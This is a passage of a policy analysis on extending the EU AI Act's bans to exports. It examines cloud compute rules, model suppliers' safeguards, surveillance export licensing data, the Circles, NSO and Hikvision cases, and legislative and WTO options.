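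The quantity of computing is the easiest thing to check. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud providers already measure each customer's computing use to bill for it, and can also limit it. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and copy data as a single system. But a customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers and stay below the threshold at every one. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how BIS adds up capacity.

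The user is harder to check. Data centres, chip exporters and chip factories must look for direct and indirect ownership by companies in the listed countries. Tan, writing six months before the rule, warned that anonymous shell companies can hide a customer's owners and private networks can disguise its location. BIS was already struggling to police physical chips, so cloud providers would have to do much of the work. That burden might lead some foreign data centres to use Chinese chips, although China has few to export.

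The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, suggests how long these checks can take. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary was still complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to it.

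The purpose is the hardest of the three to determine. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical means. A customer could say that it uses its chips to recommend videos, but train a language model on the same chips at night. BIS has reduced this problem by using purpose only to exempt a harmless activity, so a customer who wants the exemption has a reason to provide evidence. Regulators enforcing a rule against social scoring would have to detect a purpose that the customer had a reason to hide.

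The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because sending chips to them isn't an export, so Chinese companies can still rent computing there. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law. Commerce may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026).

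BIS had already tried a narrower method in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which requires buyers to screen their own remote customers (Federal Register, 2026). Licence conditions also restrict renting out the chips to companies whose parent is in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. A European authority could attach similar conditions to a model's weights, but only if the model already needed a licence.

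### What a model supplier can see and stop

A company that hosts a model sees more than one that rents out chips, because every prompt and picture passes through its servers. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, providers of general-purpose systems should use that position. They should not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a banned way or to be used directly by customers for a banned practice. Where they can foresee misuse, they should build in effective and verifiable safeguards, as far as is feasible and proportionate. They should exclude banned practices in their terms of use, and customers should not bypass the safeguards.

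The guidelines concern the EU market. A company that runs one version of its service worldwide will apply the same safeguards abroad, but the AI Act does not require it to.

Some suppliers already forbid these practices everywhere. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban social scoring and inferring emotions at work or in education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. These bans closely match Article 5. Anthropic's September 2025 policy also bans inferring emotions outside workplaces and schools, but it forbids rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour only when this is done without notification or consent. A city that announced its scoring scheme could therefore argue that it had complied with Anthropic's policy, even though the AI Act would still ban the scheme.

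These policies can be hard to enforce. If a teacher uploads a photograph of a classroom and asks who looks bored, the supplier can train the model to refuse, or it can flag the account. But an integrator could cut out the faces and send them one at a time. The supplier would then see only a series of portraits from the integrator's account, and couldn't tell whether they showed pupils or shoppers, whose emotions the customer may lawfully read. Under some business contracts, the supplier also doesn't keep the customer's prompts, so it has little to investigate afterwards.

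Social scoring may be easier to notice because someone has to send the residents' files, but the supplier still can't see whether the city uses the score to refuse someone a flat.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. Providers can find such surveillance projects in their logs, but this user had described the project openly, and a customer who sent only the data would have been harder to catch.

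Suppliers have put more visible effort into stopping distillation, which means training a rival model on their model's answers. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the US government. Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to run more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 1,150 per account, which a busy individual could reach. Distillation costs suppliers money, so they have a commercial reason to look for it that they lack with emotion recognition.

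Checks on customers vary as well. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sell to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, although the Pentagon has placed the parent companies on a list of firms with alleged military ties. OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", and said it serves such companies where it can enforce its safeguards. Anthropic refuses Chinese companies and the foreign entities they own. Neither approach would identify a customer that uses a model for social scoring, which might be a city government in a country with no restrictions.

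Suppose the company in case C finds from its logs that a foreign security ministry is uploading thousands of photographs of pupils and asking which look disloyal. The company now knows far more about the end use than a camera exporter normally would, and it can close the account within minutes. But EU export law doesn't require it to close the account or tell anyone, because the model is not a cyber-surveillance item and the company may not have exported anything. An American supplier would usually be in the same position, unless BIS had sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

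## What controls on surveillance exports have achieved

EU exporters already need licences for phone interception equipment, spyware and internet monitoring systems. National authorities' handling of these licence applications is the best evidence of what would happen if the EU also required licences for AI systems built for banned practices.

### Few refusals, and hardly any unlisted items

In 2024 member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, issued 293 licences and refused 13 applications, according to the European Commission's annual report on dual-use exports. In 2023 they issued 330 licences and refused 20 applications, so refusals fell from 5.7% of decisions to 4.2%. For other dual-use items, states refused 487 applications and issued 18,549 individual licences, a refusal rate of about 2.6%. The comparison is rough because the 487 may include refusals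 of other types of licence, but authorities seem somewhat stricter about surveillance items.

The European Commission's data annex breaks the applications down by type:

| Type of item | Applications in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications interception systems | 233 |
| Communication monitoring software | 46 |
| Intrusion software | 18 |
| Internet surveillance systems | 11 |
| Other listed items that can serve for surveillance | 4 |
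| Remainder, with no type given | 8 |

The first five rows cover items on the EU control list. The Commission gives no figure for unlisted items, which the surveillance clause is meant to cover. The eight remaining applications may have concerned unlisted items, or states may have reported them without a type. Luxembourg issued at least one licence in 2024 but isn't among the states that received applications for any of the five listed types. It may have licensed an unlisted item, or it may have approved an application from the year before.

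Even if all eight concerned unlisted items, they would make up only 2.5% of the total, more than three years after the clause took effect. The number may have risen since, because the guidelines that explain the clause to exporters came out only in October 2024. The figures leave out cases in which an exporter notified its authority and the authority decided that no licence was needed, so they can't show how often the clause made a company reconsider an export.

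### Why outsiders can't match products with destinations

The 2024 applications concerned 71 destinations, including Canada and Norway but also Azerbaijan, Egypt, Libya, Rwanda and Turkmenistan. An outsider can't tell what someone wanted to sell to Libya, which member state handled the application, or whether it approved the sale.

The EU's annual report on dual-use exports does not show which surveillance technology went to which country. This results from the Commission's reporting guidelines of January 2024, which Respectus' *EU* (2024) reproduces. Member states report the types of item and the destinations separately, and the Commission publishes approvals and refusals only as EU totals. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (May 2026) argues that this defeats the purpose of the Dual-Use Regulation, which requires the annual report to cover applications by item, issuing state and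 destination, and the decisions on them. Human Rights Watch reads that requirement as a duty to present those facts together.

The Commission replied that, when it adopted the guidelines, only a few companies exported such items, so more detailed figures might have identified them or breached commercial confidentiality. According to the guidelines, details could also undermine decisions to restrict exports, presumably because a competitor in another country would learn of a lost sale.

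Both concerns have some merit. In a country with one well-known exporter, naming the product and destination may identify the seller. But the Regulation doesn't require company names, and Bulgaria already publishes the names of licensed exporters on a ministry website. The worry about undercutting applies to refusals, so the Commission could list products by destination only for approved sales.

Human Rights Watch also tried to get the figures from the member states. From late 2024 to early 2026 it used freedom of information laws to ask the licensing authorities of all 27 for the data on surveillance exports they had already given the Commission. Seven states supplied documents: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight authorities, two of them regional bodies in Belgium, said they had reported no such exports. Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused,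 and France didn't answer. The Netherlands and Slovenia asked the Commission how to respond, then sent refusals that copied its suggested wording almost exactly.

The Human Rights Watch study lacks data from some of the largest exporters. Human Rights Watch chose its two main cases because researchers had already documented abuses in the destination countries. The study can therefore show that member states approve sales to such countries, but not how often.

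### Approved sales to governments with poor records

In the first case, Bulgaria licensed one or more companies to export spyware, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Researchers had already shown that the Azerbaijani authorities used both kinds of technology against journalists and civil society. The documents don't name the seller or the product. The Bulgarian economy ministry told Human Rights Watch that it doesn't allow exports that conflict with the country's human rights commitments, but it would not discuss these sales, citing commercial secrecy.

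In the second case, Poland approved exports of phone interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Human Rights Watch could infer the approval only because Poland had received applications for a single type of technology and had refused none of them. Rwanda's government has used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and dissidents. The Polish ministry said that several agencies had assessed the case and found no risk of human rights violations. Without the name of the end user, nobody outside the Polish government can judge whether that finding was reasonable.

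In June 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) published more detailed evidence from Bulgaria. It had obtained licensing records from 2018 to 2023 for Circles, a surveillance company based there that shares its owners with NSO Group. It checked the files' metadata and compared their export codes with those in documents the ministry had released. Bulgaria had licensed exports to 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates, and the customers included intelligence services, police forces and armies. The products were:

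- Landmark, which finds people through the location of their phones
- VOLE, which intercepts a target's calls remotely, probably by exploiting weaknesses in the signalling system that connects the world's phone networks
- Saphire, which can order a phone company to give a device a new internet address, probably so that someone can intercept its traffic
- Pixcell, a line of devices that intercept the calls, messages and internet data of nearby phones

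The records show what Circles had permission to sell but not what it delivered. Some of the licences predate the current Regulation, which took effect in September 2021, but the older Regulation already covered phone interception equipment and required states to consider human rights.

The Commission answered that member states are "solely responsible for licensing decisions on dual-use exports", which is correct as a description of the law. Under the EU's arms export rules, states must refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item for internal repression, but the Dual-Use Regulation only requires them to take those rules into account. Two authorities can therefore reach different decisions about the same buyer, and neither has to explain its decision in public.

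In 2022 the Greek government confirmed to the New York Times that it had licensed Intellexa to sell the spyware Predator to Madagascar. Tal Dillian, who founded Intellexa, also co-founded Circles. In February 2026 an Athens court found him guilty over the use of Intellexa's spyware against Greek journalists, politicians and others, and he has indicated that he is appealing.

### Sales that never reached a licensing officer

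In all these cases the product was on the control list and the authority approved the sale, so a better definition of the controlled products would not have changed the outcome. It might have helped with other sales, which went ahead because the rules didn't cover the product.

MSAB, a Swedish company, makes tools that police connect to a phone to get past its passcode and copy its messages, photos and location history. Trade data show that it has exported them to India every year from 2023. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that controls on such tools may not apply, because the guidelines exclude tools not specially designed for covert surveillance. The authority may be applying this reading elsewhere, and other member states may share it. Mulassano (2026) reports in *Dual-use goods* that member states received no applications for forensic or investigative tools in 2024.

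Human Rights Watch calls this a loophole and says the tools meet every functional criterion for control, which goes a little too far. People whose phones the police have seized usually know it, so the extraction isn't obviously covert, even if they never agreed to it. Human Rights Watch also found no evidence that Indian authorities had misused MSAB's products. Still, the word "covert" leaves out a lot. An activist whose contacts the police have copied from a confiscated phone isn't much better off for knowing about it. The same word also keeps the classroom product in case A outside the surveillance clause.

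Exporters can also ignore the rules. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. They allege that the managers disguised the deal by running it through a company in Bulgaria.

| Sale | Did the controls cover the product? | What the authority did | What went wrong, if the critics are right |
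|---|---|---|---|
| Interception systems, Poland to Rwanda | Yes | Approved it | The licensing decision |
| Predator spyware, Greece to Madagascar | Yes | Approved it | The licensing decision |
| Phone extraction tools, Sweden to India | Probably not | Had nothing to decide | The definition |
| FinFisher spyware, Germany to Turkey | Yes | Received no application, according to prosecutors | Enforcement |

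A new control-list entry for a banned AI practice, such as software that infers religion from faces, would fix the definition of what is controlled. But applications would still go to the national authorities that approved about 96% of surveillance exports in 2024. Unless the EU also told those authorities when to refuse, as it does for torture equipment, the entry might do little more than add paperwork.

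### Who sells facial recognition, and who buys it

The EU figures contain almost no information about AI, because the listed items are mostly for intercepting communications. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the trade in facial recognition more directly in a 2023 working paper. They compiled 1,636 deals in which companies exported AI to 136 countries. Chinese companies accounted for 201 of the deals involving facial recognition, and American companies for 128.

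The economists also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. The same pattern did not appear in China's exports of other advanced technologies or in AI exports from the United States, which suggests that these countries were not just buying more Chinese technology or more AI in general. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

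This is good evidence that some governments buy the technology to deal with unrest, but weaker evidence that the technology makes them more repressive. A government that is already becoming more authoritarian may buy cameras as part of the same programme. Counting deals also gives a contract for one police station the same weight as one for a national system.

An earlier paper by the same four economists helps explain China's lead. It found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Demand from the Chinese state thus helps pay for products that Chinese companies can sell abroad, and European and American export controls do not reduce that demand.

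Western suppliers still matter. American companies took part in more than a hundred of the facial recognition deals, and some buyers may prefer a European product or already own one. But if Europe refused to sell, most buyers would find an established Chinese alternative on the market.

### When a government cuts off a buyer or a seller

The EU does not publish which sales its authorities refused, so researchers can't follow a disappointed buyer to see whether it found another supplier. The US Entity List names its targets, which makes its effects a little easier to study. Four of the Chinese companies that the United States listed in October 2019 over repression in Xinjiang publish annual accounts:

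| Company | Main business when listed | Revenue in 2019, billion yuan | Revenue in 2024, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Cameras | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Dahua | Cameras | 26.1 | 32.2 |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | 10.1 | 23.3 |
| SenseTime | Image recognition | 3.0 | 3.8 |

All four companies grew. Hikvision prepared for restrictions by roughly doubling its inventory during 2019, and Chinese designers could supply many of the chips used in cameras. But revenue alone makes the companies look healthier than they were. Hikvision's profit was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2019, and SenseTime kept losing money and turned to generative AI, which brought in most of its revenue by 2024. Two other firms on the list, Megvii and Yitu, gave up plans to sell shares to the public.

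It's hard to say how much of this the Entity List caused. The US government also barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras, stopped approving new models for the US market, and banned Americans from investing in SenseTime. Chinese cities cut their spending as well. The companies might have grown faster without the listing, but they kept supplying surveillance systems.

The restrictions also had costs at home. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere, who studied US export controls on Chinese companies in general, found that affected American suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value. They found no sign that these suppliers had replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

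Listing seems to have hurt spyware makers more than it hurt Hikvision. The United States added NSO Group to the Entity List in November 2021, and within weeks the rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default. The American defence contractor L3Harris considered buying NSO's technology but dropped the idea in 2022, after the White House objected. NSO depended on foreign lenders and on a small group of wealthy government customers who cared about its reputation, whereas Hikvision had a huge home market. Lawsuits by Apple and WhatsApp and press coverage of Pegasus also hurt NSO, so the listing was not the only cause of its troubles. The company survived, and American investors bought it in 2025.

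Israel also tightened its controls in November 2021, reportedly cutting the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. Some smaller Israeli spyware companies closed, and other developers set up in Europe, notably in Barcelona. Strict licensing in one country can therefore push the trade to a more lenient one, and the same could happen between EU member states.

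Even so, spyware is a favourable case for export controls. It relies on undisclosed flaws in phones, which few people can find, and it stops working once the phone's maker fixes them, so a customer that loses its supplier soon can't use it. Emotion recognition and social scoring software doesn't stop working in this way, and a customer without a copy can buy from a Chinese vendor.

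## Proposals for extending the bans abroad, and the arguments about them

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to stop EU companies from selling prohibited AI systems abroad, but the clause was dropped in negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states. Campaigners still want such a rule. The EU could write one into the AI Act, as Parliament tried to do. It could also change its export controls, sanction particular buyers, or place duties on sellers.

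### The export ban Parliament voted for

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists whom the Act covers. In its amendments of 14 June 2023, the European Parliament added providers who market prohibited systems, or put them into service, outside the Union, if the provider or distributor is located inside it. Parliament explained in a recital that systems intended for these practices "should equally be deemed to be unacceptable outside the Union" because they harm fundamental rights.

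For the classroom product in case A, this would have been much simpler than the surveillance clause in the Dual-Use Regulation. The seller would have had to ask only whether it was offering the product for use in schools, and nobody would have had to show that the surveillance was covert or led to repression. No authority could have approved the sale.

The drafting needed work because "placing on the market" in the Act refers only to the Union market. But the recital made Parliament's meaning clear, and defining "export" would have solved the problem.

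The Council raised a different objection, about the legal basis. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document of 25 September, sets out the institutions' texts side by side. A bracketed comment next to the clause reads: "It seems similar to exports, which are not under the same legal basis". In a version dated 24 November, the Council's Presidency, then held by Spain, proposed deleting the clause and gave no reason. The deal the institutions reached on the Act two weeks later did not include the clause.

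The comment about the legal basis is correct. The EU can legislate only under powers that its treaties give it. The AI Act rests on the powers over the internal market and data protection, whereas the Dual-Use and Anti-Torture Regulations rest on the power over trade policy. But a law can rest on more than one power. The EU's 2024 regulation on products made with forced labour, which bans both their sale in the Union and their export, rests on both the market and trade powers. The Council's objection could therefore have been met by adding a legal basis, which is awkward late in a negotiation but possible.

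Governments were also reluctant about the bans in general. In the November document, the Presidency reported that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on this subject and recommended accepting only some of the bans that Parliament wanted to add. The EU had another chance to address exports in the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus added the two new bans but did not change the territorial scope.

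### Sales that a copied ban would miss

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the Commission's first draft for still letting EU companies export police biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU. It cited as examples the French firm Idemia/Morpho, which sold facial recognition to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau, and the Dutch firm Noldus, which sold FaceReader, a tool for analysing facial expressions, to China's Ministry of Public Security.

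An export ban that copied the final Article 5 exactly would probably have stopped neither sale. Article 5 lets companies sell live facial recognition to police, and its ban on emotion recognition does not cover a police ministry's use of it to question suspects.

Parliament's version would have gone further, because its longer list of bans included emotion recognition by police and border guards. Its export clause also covered any system "referred to in Article 5", which arguably included live facial recognition. In that case, the EU would have banned exporting a product that companies could lawfully sell to police at home. Stopping sales like these two requires a longer list of bans or a separate export rule for police technology.

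### What campaigners and companies have asked for

During the negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* accused the EU of a "flagrant double-standard". Besides the sales to China, it cited a Dutch company's cameras, which Israeli police have used in occupied East Jerusalem. The example shows that campaigners expect an export ban to cover more than Parliament's clause, which would not have applied to an ordinary camera because such a camera isn't an AI system for a prohibited practice.

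In April 2024, Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint criticism with European Digital Rights, Access Now and other groups, objected that exported high-risk systems would also not have to meet the Act's technical and transparency requirements. Applying those requirements to exports would cover many products that the bans miss, such as facial recognition for police and emotion recognition for shops. It would also be a much larger change, since sellers would have to follow European rules as well as those of the buyer's country. When the bans began to apply, AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) called the export gap a "dangerous loophole".

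Companies have mostly argued about how existing controls should work. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, supported voluntary guidance on surveillance exports in its *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023), but did not want the guidance to interfere with an exporter's own timely decision about whether it needs a licence. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, saw a "possible loophole" in the same draft guidelines because a theoretical risk of abuse would not count as awareness. The final guidelines still exclude theoretical risks.

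### Changing the export controls

As soon as the EU adopted the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, critics called for adding items designed for biometric identification to both the EU and Wassenaar control lists (Scoop, *New EU Dual Use Export Control Rules Finally Adopted*). Such an entry would have required a licence for the sale to Shanghai, which the French authority could have granted or refused. Tools for some other practices that the AI Act bans, notably face scraping and sorting people by race or religion, would also fit on a list, but social scoring would not.

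A catch-all control could instead name the prohibited practices as end uses. A hypothetical version might read:

> An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted AI system, model or related software if it knows or has grounds to suspect, or if the authority informs it, that someone intends to use the item for a practice that would breach Article 5 of the AI Act if it took place in the Union.

This wording drops the surveillance clause's requirement that a product be designed for covert surveillance. It also lists practices for which the Commission has already published examples, rather than leaving open what counts as a serious human rights violation.

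EU rules would sometimes be hard to apply to a foreign buyer. For live facial recognition, an export official would have to decide whether a warrant from a judge outside the EU counts the same as an EU warrant.

### Sanctions and company duties

The EU can also act against particular buyers. Since December 2020, its human rights sanctions regime has allowed the Council to freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for serious abuses. Nobody in the EU may then make funds or economic resources available to them. Economic resources include intangible assets, so the prohibition may cover some software sales. The regime is a less direct tool than the US Entity List, which requires a licence for the items themselves.

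The Council used these powers in March 2021 against four Chinese officials and the public security bureau of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state economic and paramilitary organisation. China retaliated the same day with sanctions on European politicians, researchers and institutions, and Parliament then froze its work on an investment agreement with China. All 27 governments must agree to each listing, so one government that fears retaliation can block it.

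The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 would miss many of these sales. It requires large companies to look for human rights harms in their own operations and among certain business partners. On the sales side, it covers partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, but not the customer who uses it. It also excludes the distribution of dual-use items once a state has authorised their export. The EU has since limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and postponed it to 2029, so most makers of classroom software would be far too small to be covered. A duty on every seller of emotion-recognition or scoring systems to check its customers would fit better, but the EU would have to create it.

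### The options applied to the three cases

| Option | Case A: classroom product | Case B: scoring platform | Case C: general-purpose model | Lawful exports caught | Who must know what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban in the AI Act | Stopped if the seller offers it for schools | Stopped if the seller intends the unjustified treatment, and perhaps if the platform can cause it | Not stopped | Few | The seller: the system's intended purpose |
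| New list entries | Needs a licence under a broad entry | No workable entry | Not covered | Many, such as emotion recognition for shops and call centres | The seller: technical features and design purpose. The authority: the buyer's record |
| Catch-all naming the practices | Needs a licence if the seller knows or suspects use in schools | Needs a licence if the seller knows or suspects how the city will use the scores | Needs a licence for weights if the seller knows or suspects the customer's plan; network access is unsettled | Few, though checks may delay some | The seller or the authority: the customer's plans |
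| Sanctions on buyers | Stopped only for a sanctioned buyer | Stopped if the city is under sanctions | Sales to a sanctioned customer stopped; public downloads hard to stop | Most other sales to that buyer | The government: the buyer's conduct. The seller: the buyer's identity and owners |
| Due diligence duties | Depends on what the seller finds and does | Depends on what the seller finds and does | Depends on what the seller finds and does | None directly | The seller: the risk that customers will cause harm |

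The catch-all control works well in case A, because the seller of a classroom product already knows how it will be used. It works less well when a distributor resells a general emotion-recognition tool to a school without telling the maker.

In case C, a rule that depends on knowledge could discourage companies from reviewing their customers' prompts. A company that reviews them may discover a plan to score residents and then need a licence or have to report it, while a competitor that keeps no records would have no such duty. The EU could reduce this problem by combining the catch-all with a duty to check, as the surveillance clause does by tying awareness to the exporter's "due diligence findings", according to the European Commission's summary. Checking would not help with weights that anyone can download.

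### Arguments about selling what the EU bans

In its recital, Parliament appeals to consistency, arguing that a European company should not profit elsewhere from a practice that violates fundamental rights in Europe. A defender of the present law could answer that Article 5's many exceptions suggest that the bans reflect a judgement about particular settings in Europe as well as about dignity. That answer is reasonable for police identification, where EU law relies on national legislation and prior authorisation that other countries may organise differently. It is much weaker for emotion recognition in schools, because teachers have power over pupils everywhere.

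Another objection is that other states are entitled to set their own rules, and an elected government might decide that emotion recognition helps teachers. An export ban would leave it free to do so, because the ban would bind only sellers in the EU. The EU already refuses to supply execution equipment to countries where executions are lawful. The objection is stronger against a licensing system, in which European officials judge another country's courts and police before its government can buy a product. Europeans were themselves subject to a foreign government's decision in June 2026, when the American order to Anthropic cut them off from two models.

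A ban might not protect anyone, since most buyers of facial recognition could turn to an established Chinese supplier. Supporters can reply that the same is true of some torture equipment, and that the EU bans that trade partly to stop its own businesses from profiting. This is a good reply if the aim is to keep European companies out of the trade, but it doesn't answer the objection if the aim is to protect pupils abroad. Amnesty has used both arguments. If every buyer found another seller, a ban could still achieve the first aim, but it would fail to achieve the second.

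The burden on lawful trade depends on the form of the control. Companies that sell in the EU already have to work out whether Article 5 prohibits their products, so an export ban with the same conditions would add little work. A broad entry on the control list would require them to apply for licences even for sales that are lawful in the EU. The Dual-Use Regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain apply only to listed items, so a new catch-all could cause problems for researchers. It would need its own exemptions, or it could repeat the early mistakes of the intrusion software controls.

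Another objection is that export controls exist to protect security, and that the EU and the United States would be pursuing different ends. The two systems differ in emphasis, but both already take human rights into account, the EU's through the surveillance clause and the US's through the Entity List. In 2023 the United States and more than 20 other governments, many of them in the EU, also endorsed a voluntary code on considering human rights in export licensing. The difference matters mostly for cooperation. Facial recognition for police has a plausible connection with security, and the US proposal on crowd scanning shows that agreement is possible. Emotion recognition in classrooms has almost no connection with security, so the EU would probably have to act alone.

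### Would world trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not, in general, ban or restrict exports of goods to one another. That rule would apply to a camera with emotion-recognition software inside it. Downloaded software may count as a service instead, and the WTO's agreement on services has no comparable general rule against export restrictions. WTO members have never settled which agreement covers downloads.

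If the rule on goods applies, the EU could rely on an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals. The best precedent is the EU's ban on seal products. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that Europeans' moral concern about the killing of seals could justify the ban, although most of the hunting took place outside the EU. The EU still lost part of the case because it did not apply its exemption for indigenous hunters fairly across countries. The Appellate Body left open whether the public morals exception has territorial limits.

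On that precedent, an export ban that mirrored Article 5 would have a fair chance of being upheld, since the EU could point to the same ban at home. The EU would find it harder to defend blocking sales of emotion-recognition software to a foreign shop when a shop in Lyon may use it. A licensing authority that approved sales to one country and refused the same sales to another would also need evidence about the particular buyers.

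The security exception would help less. It covers supplies for military establishments and action in an emergency in international relations, among other things. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether such an emergency existed. The exception might cover software for an army but would probably not cover software for a school. The Appellate Body has had no members since late 2020, but the EU and China take part in an interim appeal arrangement, so a Chinese complaint could still lead to a final ruling, although retaliation like China's in 2021 would come much faster.

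### The 2026 evaluation

The next opportunity to change the export rules is the overall evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation, which the European Commission launched in June 2026 and announced in *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The Commission will look for shortcomings in the current system and report to Parliament and the Council. Any change to the catch-all clauses would then need a legislative proposal.

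The evaluation covers more than human rights. According to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, it will examine whether the Regulation has helped to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to ensure respect for fundamental rights and humanitarian law. It will also examine whether the Regulation has kept burdens on legitimate trade low, made EU industry more competitive, and promoted innovation and international research. The targeted consultation for specialists closed on 11 September and the public one on 15 October. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission justifies possible changes by citing new security threats and the need to reduce businesses' administrative work.

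Supporters of an export ban are therefore asking for a new control in an exercise partly meant to reduce paperwork. They also face a commercial obstacle, because member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of the EU's goods exports. China was the largest destination, with a quarter of the total by value.
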